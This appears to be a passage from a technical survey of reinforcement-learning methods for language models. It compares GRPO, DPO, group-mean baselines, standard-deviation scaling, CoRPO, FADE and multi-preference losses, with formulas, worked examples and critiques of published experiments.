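In the centred update, the factor on each pair is the gap in quality between its two responses, so responses 1 and 4 of the sky example get six times the push of responses 1 and 2. DPO ignores the size of the gap. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both values of r are zero and every pair gets the same factor, σ(0) = 0.5. The factor then falls as the policy learns the pair. With β = 0.1, once training has widened the difference in log-probability between the two responses by 20, the factor is σ(−2), or about 0.12. In the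 centred update, the factor for a given pair stays the same as the policy learns. The update fades because the policy stops writing the worse response, which requires fresh samples, whereas DPO's pairs usually come from a fixed dataset.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that the two methods are nevertheless the same underneath, and their subtitle is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". Their case covers pass-or-fail scores. If a fraction p of the group passes, the centred update is

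p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)

where g⁺ is now the average gradient of the passing responses and g⁻ that of the failing ones. Dividing by the standard deviation changes p(1 − p) to its square root. Wu and colleagues define a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises positive examples and lowers negative ones, with coefficients that depend on the design of the loss. GRPO and DPO both satisfy this definition.

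Many other methods also raise passing responses and lower failing ones. REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.5 does this, yet it isn't a form of DPO. The definition doesn't specify the coefficients, which is where GRPO and DPO differ. The formula is correct and useful, and it is close to Mroueh's earlier result for pass-or-fail scores. It shows that the group mean gives the passing and failing sides equal total weight, which a fixed baseline does only if it happens to equal the group mean.

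Wu and colleagues also use the contrast to explain why GRPO's updates are less noisy, but this explanation is doubtful. They prove that subtracting g⁻ from g⁺ lowers the variance if the two are positively correlated and the coefficient is in the right range. They expect such a correlation because the same model writes both responses to the same prompt. But responses sampled independently for one prompt have independent gradients. And since g averages to zero over the policy's responses, the expected gradients of passing and failing responses must point in opposite directions. In the two-response example at p = 0.9, they are +0.1 and −0.9. A more likely reason for the benefit is that failing responses contain information about ∇J, which an update with absolute scores of 1 and 0 ignores because it gives them no weight.

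The experiment compared groups of two with groups of 16 on mathematics problems, using small models from 2024 and one from early 2025. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. For example, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 47.2% to 75.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark with groups of two, against 75.9% with groups of 16. The larger groups still did better in 19 of the 25 comparisons of average accuracy, including all 15 with the smaller models, and the largest deficit for groups of two was close to five points.

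The two arms also differed in more than group size. The learning rate was eight times as high for groups of two. Each training batch had 512 responses in both arms, but these came from 256 prompts for groups of two and 32 in the other arm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of smaller groups from that of more varied batches.

GRPO with groups of two can be explained without DPO. The expected gradient is right as long as the baseline is independent of the response being scored, even if the baseline is not an accurate mean. Wu and colleagues say the usual account of GRPO would rule out groups of two because two scores can't give an accurate mean. When one response passes and the other fails, the centred scores are +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation, 0.5, to get +1 and −1, which are also the leave-one-out deviations. With pass-or-fail scores, GRPO and RLOO therefore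 use the same weights for groups of two.

### How close the group mean comes to the true mean

Averages over pairs have a long history in statistics. Hoeffding described them in 1948 under the name U-statistics, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply his theory to the update. With the leave-one-out mean as the baseline, the update is the average over all pairs in the group of

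½ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)

Hoeffding's method splits such an average into uncorrelated parts. Here there are three: the true gradient ∇J, the error that would remain if the learner subtracted the policy's true mean score μ, and an extra error from having to estimate μ. Zhou and colleagues call the imaginary algorithm that knows μ the oracle. For a single prompt, they find that the mean squared error of the update is

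V/G + O(E[|g|²]/G²)

V is the variance of (S − μ)g for one response, so V/G is the oracle's error. The O(…) term is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/G². Doubling the group size halves the oracle's error and divides the remainder by about four. With a batch of B prompts, both terms are also divided by B, and the differences between prompts add a new term that is the same for every baseline.

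The theorem assumes bounded scores and independent responses sampled from the current policy. It covers the plain centred update, and a supplement extends the analysis to division by the standard deviation, the probability ratios and the penalty.

The remainder has an exact form, (Var(S) E[|g|²] + |∇J|²) / (G(G − 1)), which makes it possible to put numbers on the two-response example. With p = 0.9 and scores of 9 and 8:

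| Group size | Variance with the true mean | Variance with the leave-one-out mean | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0288 | 0.0369 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.0144 | 0.0158 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.0072 | 0.0075 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.0036 | 0.0037 | 2% |

Not knowing the true mean probably increases the variance somewhat more for a language model. If the length of g is unrelated to the score and the noise is much larger than the gradient, the total variance is about V/(G − 1). The effect is then the same as losing one response per group, so a group of 16 is about as informative as 15 responses would be to the oracle.

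Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 arithmetic questions with pass-or-fail scores. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with half a billion parameters, in three versions of increasing ability: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the tuned model with worked examples in its prompt. For group sizes of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, they measured the error of the gradient with no baseline, with the leave-one-out mean and with the true mean. The error was largest without a baseline in every case. With the leave-one-out mean, it was close to the error with the true mean for groups of 8, and nearly indistinguishable from it for groups of 32 and 64.

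The toy calculation with a 90% pass rate raised the possibility that subtracting the mean makes pass-or-fail updates noisier. This experiment showed no sign of that, even for the strongest version of the model. But the errors are for all 500 questions together, so individual easy questions could still get noisier updates.

Matching the oracle is a more modest achievement than it sounds, because the true mean usually gives a noisier gradient estimate than b* does. Zhou and colleagues prove that the group mean is asymptotically the best baseline among those that depend only on the prompt, but they assume that |g|² and the score are uncorrelated. They defend this assumption by citing the success of PPO and similar algorithms, which is indirect evidence at best. Li and colleagues improved results by weighting scores by approximate gradient length, which counts against the assumption.

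They also extend the equivalence from a single update to the trained policy, so that with large groups GRPO's final shortfall from the best possible policy matches the oracle's. This result requires much stronger assumptions. The learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/t as training continues indefinitely, and the gradient may be small only when the policy is already close to the best one. The two-response policy violates the gradient condition when it almost always writes the worse answer, because its gradient p(1 − p) is then close to zero even though the policy is far from the best one. The experiment measured gradients from fixed policies, so it supports only the result about single updates.

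Even the true mean is a poor baseline when one sample is a whole conversation. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models for social dialogues such as negotiations, with a score after every turn, and analysed a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean of all turn scores in a group. Including a dialogue's own scores in that mean leaves an error of order 1/G that can change the update's direction, instead of only shrinking it by a constant factor.

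Larger groups remove that error, but the group mean still ignores what has happened so far in the dialogue. The rest of the dialogue will probably score badly after the other speaker has refused an offer and well after an acceptance, yet the baseline is the same in both cases. For each turn, this mismatch adds noise equal to the average of |g|² times the squared distance between the baseline and the score that the policy can actually expect from that point on. Wang and colleagues therefore went back to PPO, whose value network takes the conversation so far into account. By their analysis, GRPO would still be less noisy if the value network's errors were larger than this mismatch.

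Their version of Qwen2.5-7B achieved its social goal in 52.3% of dialogues on one benchmark, compared with 48.6% for an earlier method that trained the same model with GRPO on single turns. The two methods also use different scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the baseline contributed.

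## How centring divides weight between better and worse responses

Centring pushes below-average responses down and makes the weights in each group add up to zero, so the total push up equals the total push down. It also gives more weight per response to the rarer outcome. In the sky example, the one bad answer has a weight of −4, and the weights of the three good answers add up to +4.

### Passing and failing responses

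The effect is easiest to calculate with pass-or-fail scores. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to a wrong one, and k of the G responses are correct. The group mean is k/G, so each correct response gets a weight of 1 − k/G and each wrong one gets −k/G. For a group of eight:

| Correct responses | Weight of each correct response | Weight of each wrong response | Total push in each direction |
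|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |

When only one response in a group of eight succeeds on a hard prompt, centring gives it seven times the weight of each failure. A lone failure on an easy prompt likewise gets seven times the weight of each success. With absolute scores, every correct response gets a weight of 1, however common correct responses are, and every wrong response gets a weight of 0. Wrong responses then lose probability only because correct ones gain it.

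Grouping the responses by outcome gives the formula from the comparison with DPO. With p = k/G, and with g⁺ and g⁻ again standing for the average gradients of the correct and wrong responses, the centred update is

(1/G) [k(1 − p) g⁺ − (G − k) p g⁻] = p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)

because k/G is p and (G − k)/G is 1 − p. The same update can also be written as

(1 − p) × [p g⁺] + p × [−(1 − p) g⁻]

The first bracket is the update with absolute scores of 1 and 0, which learns only from successes. The second is the update with a fixed baseline of 1, which learns only from failures. Neither baseline depends on the sampled responses, so each bracket equals the true gradient ∇J on average. Centring blends the two estimates, relying mostly on successes when few responses pass and mostly on failures when most do. (This isn't always the less noisy blend, as the two-response policy showed at a 90% pass rate.)

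In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use this grouping to compare more than twenty weighting schemes. They multiply the weight of a passing response by the fraction that pass to get the positive mass, and do the same with failures to get the negative mass. The update is the positive mass times g⁺ minus the negative mass times g⁻.

| Weighting | Positive mass | Negative mass |
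|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores of 1 and 0 | p | 0 |
| Absolute scores of 1 and −1 | p | 1 − p |
| Centred scores | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) |
| Centred scores, failures doubled | p(1 − p) | 2p(1 − p) |
| Centred scores divided by the standard deviation | √(p(1 − p)) | √(p(1 − p)) |

The table makes the importance of the balance between the masses look clearer than it is. If passing responses have a fixed weight a and failing ones a fixed weight −b, then for a single prompt the passing responses contribute a∇J to the average update and the failing ones contribute b∇J. The total is (a + b)∇J, which points in the same direction whatever the balance. The balance can therefore matter only through noise or through its effects over many training steps.

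### Learning from only successes or only failures

The division of weight between better and worse responses matters a good deal. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model. Each figure is the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in the given number of attempts.

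| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct responses at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model whose training never directly reinforced correct answers scored within a point of GRPO on a single attempt. Training on correct responses alone also raised single-attempt accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems that the untrained model solved within 256 attempts. The MATH figures are more reliable because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50% is one problem.

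Learning only from successes amounts to using a baseline of 0, and learning only from failures amounts to using a baseline of 1. For plain REINFORCE on fresh samples, the two have the same expected update at any one step. This is only approximately true of Zhu and colleagues' runs, which took several gradient steps on each batch. The most natural explanation for the difference in results is the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines, where the policy locks in the first solution that works. A baseline of 1 avoids this because it never reinforces what the policy sampled.

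Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at single tokens. Suppose the policy's next word is "scatters" with probability 0.5, "bends" with 0.3 and "reflects" with 0.2. The network computes these probabilities from one raw number per word, called a logit. If the policy writes "reflects" and the response fails, a step against the gradient changes the three logits in the proportions +0.5, +0.3 and −0.8. The other two words gain in proportion to their existing probabilities. If the policy writes "scatters" and the response passes, the proportions are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so "bends", the more probable alternative, loses the most, even if it would also have led to a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues' formula also multiplies all these changes by the probability of the word written, which doesn't affect the proportions.

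On this account, pushing down a wrong answer helps only if the model already ranks better answers as the next most plausible. Testing Qwen models on mathematics problems therefore favours learning from failures, because these models had strong mathematical ability before this training. The second model in the study, Qwen3-4B, is an extreme case. It had already learned to reason at length in a separate "thinking" mode, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on failures alone raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored in thinking mode, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Training on successes alone did not improve the score.

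The method in the last row of the table gives correct responses a weight of +0.1 and wrong ones −1. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of about 0.91 from scores of 1 and 0. The method had the best or joint-best single-attempt score on MATH and the best 256-attempt score on AIME. Plain centring has a baseline near 0.91 only on prompts that the policy already solves about 91% of the time, so on harder prompts it relies more on successes than this method does.

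A later and larger test gives failures a less flattering report. Decugis and colleagues trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that they had first taught to reason at length, and Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. They varied the weights and evaluated each run near its peak, typically after about 20,000 steps. These are results for the smaller model on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark:

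| Weighting | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| Absolute scores | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Centred scores | 37.4% | 62.5% |
| Centred scores, failures doubled | 35.7% | 60.5% |
| Only the sole success in a group of eight counts | 33.8% | 61.1% |

The eight-point gap between absolute and centred scores is the most direct evidence here that centring helps a language model, though the paper is inconsistent about the absolute scores. It describes them as 1 and 0 but lists their masses as p and 1 − p, which fits scores of 1 and −1. If the absolute-score run used 1 and −1, it also made failed responses less likely, so the gap cannot come from that run ignoring failures.

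Doubling the weight of failures lowered both figures by about two points. The drop on a single attempt is within the measurement error, but the drop on 100 attempts is well outside it. According to Decugis and colleagues, such runs learn quickly at first but later deteriorate. This may be why their results for many attempts differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, although the tasks and the exact weights also differ. Decugis and colleagues also found that in failure-heavy runs, about 90% of the change from training was in the output layer, and 78–96% of that layer's change lay along a single direction, compared with about 61% in balanced runs. They argue that correct programs resemble each other while failures are varied, so the varied parts of the failures' gradients cancel out and leave a generic push against tokens that don't belong in code.

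The results on transfer to other tasks only partly support their claim that a bias towards failures hurts performance on mathematics competitions, which the models did not see in this training. On a single attempt at AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 43.1% with failures doubled and 37.9% with plain centring. Plain centring did better with more attempts, scoring 70.4% against 69.1% for 10 attempts and 81.4% against 79.2% for 100.

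They also derive a formula for how each step changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. One term depends on the difference between the positive and negative masses, which implies that an imbalance changes the entropy by itself. That is doubtful for the average step, because an imbalance changes the length of a prompt's average update but not its direction. They measured a tight correlation between entropy and the ratio of positive to negative weight, but noise and feedback over many steps seem a likelier cause of it than this direct effect.

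One variant strengthens the rarity effect by squaring each centred score but keeping its sign, so a lone success in a group of eight gets +0.77 and each failure gets −0.02. With the larger model, this made little difference on LiveCodeBench (62.8% against 62.0% for plain centring) but raised the single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 58.4% to 70.3%. The paper's error bars come from resampling answers rather than repeated training runs, so another run might produce a smaller gap.

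### A bad response in a worse group

Centring discards the overall level of a group's scores. If four responses score 9, 9, 8 and 6, the mean is 8 and the 6 gets a weight of −2. If four responses to another prompt score 3, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 1.5 and the 3 gets +1.5. Training then makes the response that scored 6 less likely, despite its higher score, and the one that scored 3 more likely.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, consider the second case a defect. They argue that where a score has a clear threshold for correctness, a response below it should never receive a positive weight. Pass-or-fail scores always meet this condition because a wrong response gets −k/G, but graded scores may not.

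One example comes from training a model to judge pairs of solutions to programming or mathematics problems. The model rates each solution, and its score depends on how far apart the ratings are and whether the correct solution got the better rating. A correct verdict scores 1 or 0.5. A wrong verdict scores −1, or −2 if the model was confident. In one group, a wrong verdict scored −1 while the mean was −1.125, so its centred score was +0.125. Seven scores of −1 and one of −2 would produce that mean, for instance. Training would then reinforce the seven wrong verdicts because they were less confident than the eighth. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive weight.

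The remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the threshold:

b = max(threshold, group mean)

With the threshold at 0, the verdict in the example gets −1. Once a group's mean rises above 0, the method is the same as ordinary centring, so correct responses are still weighted relative to each other.

Garg and colleagues compared this method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), with group-mean centring. They used each method to train Qwen3-8B on either programming or mathematics, then tested it on both. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts.

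| Training and test | Group mean | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Trained on programming, tested on mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO lost about 1.5 points on the subject it was trained on. On the other subject, it gained about 1.5 points in one direction of transfer and almost nothing in the other. These results only weakly support the better generalization claimed in the paper's title.

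The sign of a response's weight doesn't determine whether the response becomes more likely on average, so the theoretical objection is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a policy can produce only two responses to a prompt, one scoring 3 and one scoring 1, and produces the better one a quarter of the time. Its parameter is again the log-odds of the better response. With the mean of 1.5 as the baseline, sampling the better response changes the parameter by 1.5 × 0.75 = +1.125, and sampling the worse one changes it by (−0.5) × (−0.25) = +0.125. With a correctness threshold of 5 instead, the changes are −1.5 and +1. The average change over the policy's responses is +0.375 with either baseline.

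CoRPO therefore gives the poor response a negative weight whenever the policy samples it, but on average the response still becomes more likely at exactly the same rate, because the probability that the worse response loses must go to other responses. The gradient of the average score always favours a 3 over a 1, and if the policy writes nothing better than a 3, it improves by moving from 1s to 3s. Garg and colleagues accept that the group-mean estimate is unbiased over all possible groups, but object that individual groups often have a mean below the policy's true mean, which inflates every weight in the group. However, the mean is too high about as often as it is too low, and Zhou and colleagues showed that the resulting error shrinks quickly as groups grow.

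A developer who doesn't want a mildly wrong answer to gain on a badly wrong one can prevent this by changing the scores. If every failure gets the same lowest score, no failure can have a positive centred score, because the mean cannot be below the minimum. However, a group made up entirely of failures then has uniform scores and no effect. Partial credit is useful when a response that scores 3 is a step towards one that scores 9, but it is harder to justify when the difference between −1 and −2 is only how confidently the model was wrong.

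CoRPO may still help because a baseline above the mean keeps the policy from concentrating on whatever responses it samples, which matters if correct responses exist but are too rare to appear in most groups. At the start of training, positive weights contributed about 0.3 times as much to CoRPO's loss as negative weights, whereas under centring the two contributed about equally throughout. From midway through training to the end, the share of hard programming problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 87.0% to 81.7% with the group mean and rose from 75.6% to 80.9% with CoRPO. This is consistent with CoRPO concentrating more slowly, though it still finished slightly behind.

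### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides every weight in a group by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Because the divisor is the same for the whole group, the signs, the zero sum and the relative weight of rare outcomes don't change, but how much one prompt counts compared with another does.

For pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it changes the factor multiplying g⁺ − g⁻ from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)).

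Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for any group with at least one success and one failure, the number GRPO divides by is exactly the factor that remains in front of the update after the division. For a group of eight with one success, the factor is 0.109 without the division and 0.331 with it. For an evenly split group, it is 0.25 without the division and 0.5 with it. The division therefore raises the one-success group's weight from 44% to 66% of the evenly split group's weight.

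Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning commonly divides by a standard deviation, but usually one computed over the whole batch, which scales every question equally. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the centred score without dividing it by the standard deviation.

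After division by the standard deviation, evenly split groups still have the largest weights on average, but by a smaller margin than before. When only one response in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the average size of the weights is 0.66, compared with 1 in an even split. *What Broke & Why* therefore overstates the bias when it says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger weights than evenly split ones, which is true only of the rare response in each group.

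Plain centring gives every prompt's pass rate equal weight, so the expected update follows the gradient of the average pass rate over all prompts. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, but this does not favour prompts of medium difficulty, because the difference between g⁺ and g⁻ also depends on p. On average, that difference equals ∇p / (p(1 − p)), where p is now the policy's true pass rate. The factor therefore cancels, and the expected update for each prompt is ∇p, apart from the constant (G − 1)/G.

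With the division, it climbs something else. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that many ways of weighting pass-or-fail responses amount to maximizing the average of some increasing function h(p). The expected update for a prompt is then h′(p)∇p, so the slope h′ determines how much an improvement on that prompt counts. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives a slope of 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the function with that slope is

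h(p) = 2 arcsin √p

Raising a pass rate from 0% to 10% adds 0.64 to this function, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. Davis and Recht derive the functions for other weightings in the same way.

| Update | h(p) | Slope at 5% | Slope at 50% | Slope at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred scores | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Divided by the variance | log(p / (1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 |
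| Average gradient of the passing responses only | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

These slopes assume very large groups, and the bias is much milder in practice. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight produces 93% of the large-group gradient at a pass rate of 50%, but only 54% at a pass rate of 5%, where most groups contain no successes. The slopes for groups of eight are therefore about 1.9 and 2.5, so the harder prompt gets about a third more weight instead of more than twice as much. With plain centring, a group of eight loses one eighth of the large-group gradient at every pass rate.

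*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a consistent result from actual training. In groups of eight, excluding uniform groups, GRPO scaled up the centred scores by an average factor of 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. How often a prompt contributed at all mattered far more, as the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run and easy ones to 5.26.

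The effect on a whole dataset depends on its mix of difficulties. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. The division raised the share of total gradient weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on the goal. If the goal is the average pass rate, the division distorts it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to p itself, but they don't think the choice matters much in principle. For a single prompt, all these functions have the same maximum, and a policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximize all of them at once. The choice affects which prompts improve first when training stops before that point, or when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another.

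The evidence on whether dividing by the standard deviation helps in practice is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, kept the accuracy of GRPO while producing shorter responses. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. In GRPO, that step means long wrong answers are penalised less per token. Removing it most likely explains the shorter responses, so the comparison is weak evidence about the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own pass rate, and found that GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. However, progress on one artificial prompt doesn't affect any other, so the simulation leaves out the main reason a developer would care about the balance between prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies scoring noise when a group's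 scores are nearly equal.

A developer can favour hard prompts without also favouring easy ones. Decugis and colleagues multiplied the centred scores by 1 − p, which reduces the weight of prompts that the policy mostly solves. On LiveCodeBench, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score from 37.4% to 40.3%. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.0% to 61.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 58.4% to 41.2% on AIME 2024. Decugis and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems.

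Their own method, Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy (FADE), multiplies the centred scores by a power of 1 − p that changes during training. The power is 2 while the overall pass rate is below a third, and falls to 0 as the rate reaches 60%, which restores plain centring. When the policy's entropy drops below a target, FADE also increases the weight of failures, by up to a factor of about three. With FADE, the smaller model scored 40.7% on a single attempt and 68.2% on 100 attempts, compared with 40.3% and 66.0% for the fixed factor of 1 − p, and it reached its peak single-attempt score 20,000 steps sooner. The larger model scored 63.1% on a single attempt with FADE and 62.0% with plain centring, a difference within the measurement error.

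## Deviations from the mean in contrastive preference losses

GRPO and its variants fix each response's weight once the group is scored, whereas in a contrastive loss the weights come from the gradient. Such a loss can use the group mean to divide the group into preferred and rejected responses. It can also use the mean as the zero point for measuring how good or bad each response is, though this use has no effect in one common form of the loss.

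### The preferred set's share

DPO works on pairs, so a developer with four scored responses has to discard some or split them into pairs. In *SWEPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss that uses the whole group of responses at once. They later renamed the method Weighted Multi-Preference Optimization (W-MPO). Its unweighted form is Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO).

W-MPO first averages the quality scores for a prompt to get the group mean M. Responses that score above M form the preferred set, and all the others, including any that score exactly M, form the rejected set. Each response then gets a logit:

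z = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + α(S − M)

The first term is the quantity r(y) from DPO, and the second adds a multiple α of the centred score. A function called the softmax gives each response a share proportional to e^z, and the loss is

L = −log(A / (A + B))

where A is the sum of e^z over the preferred set and B is the sum over the rejected set. Minimizing L maximizes the preferred set's share. If no response scores above the mean, as in a uniform group, training skips the prompt.

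Setting α to zero gives MPO. With one preferred and one rejected response, MPO is exactly DPO, because A/(A + B) is then the sigmoid σ of the difference between the two logits.

To find the weight of each response, write the loss as log(A + B) − log A. A small change in a response's log-probability changes its logit by β times as much. A preferred response appears in both sums and a rejected one only in the first, so a step against the gradient moves the parameters along β Σ cᵢgᵢ, with

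- cᵢ = (e^zᵢ / A) × B/(A + B) for a preferred response
- cᵢ = −e^zᵢ / (A + B) for a rejected response

The upward and downward pushes each add up to B/(A + B), the rejected set's share of the softmax. The coefficients therefore sum to zero, like centred scores, and any gradient component shared by all the responses cancels. As the policy separates the two sets, the rejected share shrinks, and the update shrinks with it.

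### Signed and absolute deviations

The logit above follows the paper's detailed formulation, which keeps the sign of the deviation. The main text and the gradient appendix use the absolute deviation |S − M|, so a very bad response gets as large an addition as a very good one. Gupta and colleagues present the two versions as a single method, but the versions rank rejected responses in opposite orders by how strongly the loss pushes them down.

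Suppose four responses score 9, 8, 4 and 3, so their mean is 6. Let α be 0.5 and let the policy equal the reference policy, so the first term of every logit is zero. With signed deviations, the logits are 1.5, 1, −1 and −1.5, and their exponentials are 4.48, 2.72, 0.37 and 0.22, which sum to 7.79. The coefficient of the response that scored 4 is −0.37/7.79, or about −0.047. With absolute deviations, the logits are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1.5.

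| Score | Centred score | MPO | W-MPO, signed | W-MPO, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +3 | +0.25 | +0.047 | +0.31 |
| 8 | +2 | +0.25 | +0.029 | +0.19 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.25 | −0.047 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.25 | −0.029 | −0.31 |

The signed version pushes the worst response least. In this loss, a low score reduces a response's logit just as a low probability would, so the response that scored 3 enters the softmax as if the policy had already made it unlikely. Gupta and colleagues say they want the responses furthest from the mean to count most, and only the absolute version does this for rejected responses. One could defend the signed version as a way to concentrate on near misses, which are the hardest to tell from good answers, but Gupta and colleagues don't make that argument.

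For the sky question, with scores of 9, 8, 8 and 3, MPO gives the ocean answer a coefficient of −0.25. The absolute version gives it −0.55, and the signed version gives it −0.022. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales updates according to their recent size, so it matters less if the overall update is small. But rescaling doesn't change the order within the rejected set or the balance between prompts.

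For a group of two responses, the signed loss is −log σ of the difference between their DPO terms plus α times the score gap. At the start of training, the strength of the update is therefore σ(−α × gap), which for α = 0.5 is 0.38 when the gap is 1 and 0.047 when it is 6. Prompts where one response is clearly better thus have the least influence, whereas centring gives them the most. In the absolute version, the two responses are always equally far from their mean, so the same amount is added to both terms and cancels, leaving the DPO loss for any gap and any α.

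The mean also plays a different part in the two versions. With signed deviations,

e^(α(S − M)) = e^(αS) / e^(αM)

and the factor e^(αM) is the same for every response. It cancels from A/(A + B), so a developer could add αS to each logit and get exactly the same loss. The mean then does nothing except set the dividing line. With absolute deviations, the preferred responses contain a factor e^(−αM) and the rejected ones a factor e^(αM), so the mean doesn't cancel. If α is 0.5, measuring deviations from a point one unit higher, without moving any response across the line, would multiply the rejected side's weight relative to the preferred side by 2.7.

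Neither version is sensitive to a reward model's arbitrary zero, since the dividing line moves with the scores.

The difference between the versions probably persists through training. The downward push on a rejected response is proportional to e^z, so the rejected response with the highest logit always falls fastest, and over many steps the logits of the rejected responses even out. If they became equal, the response that scored 3 would have kept more of its original probability than the one that scored 4 in the signed version, and less in the absolute version. This assumes that each response's probability can move separately, which is only roughly true because the network uses the same parameters for all of them.

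### Which version the experiments used

The paper includes Python code for its loss function, which takes the absolute value of each deviation. The code refers to an object that it never defines, so it isn't exactly the program that ran, but it is the best available evidence that the experiments used absolute deviations.

The code also divides the scores by α instead of multiplying them, and then multiplies the whole logit by β:

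z = β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + |S − M|/α]

The coefficient on the deviation is therefore β/α. Gupta and colleagues recommend a β between 0.01 and 0.05 and an α of 10, so the coefficient is between 0.001 and 0.005. With scores of 9, 8, 4 and 3, even the larger value produces pushes of 0.2506 and 0.2494 in each direction, compared with 0.25 in MPO. At that value, a deviation of 20 points would change a response's weight in the softmax by about 10%. If the experiments ran this code with these settings, the weighting had almost no effect, and any difference in results between MPO and W-MPO needs another explanation.

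The W-MPO paper's account of tuning α doesn't settle how α scales the deviations. Of the several values tried on a model built on Mistral 7B, 0.1 gave the best win rate, 20.3%. That would match the recommended 10 if this α is a multiplier and the one in the code is a divisor. The paper reports that a value of 0.01 compressed the deviations too much and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. But W-MPO with its deviations compressed to zero is MPO, which scored 18.4% on the same benchmark with the same base model. Either the 0.01 setting actually magnified the deviations, or something else in the training made a difference of about four points.

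### MPO and W-MPO on AlpacaEval 2

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the win rates are of historical interest. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, an AI judge compares the trained model's answer with a baseline model's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

In the main comparison, each model wrote five responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 instructions, and a reward model scored each response.

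| Model | Measure | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Raw win rate | 29.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 49.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Raw win rate | 50.6% | 52.5% |

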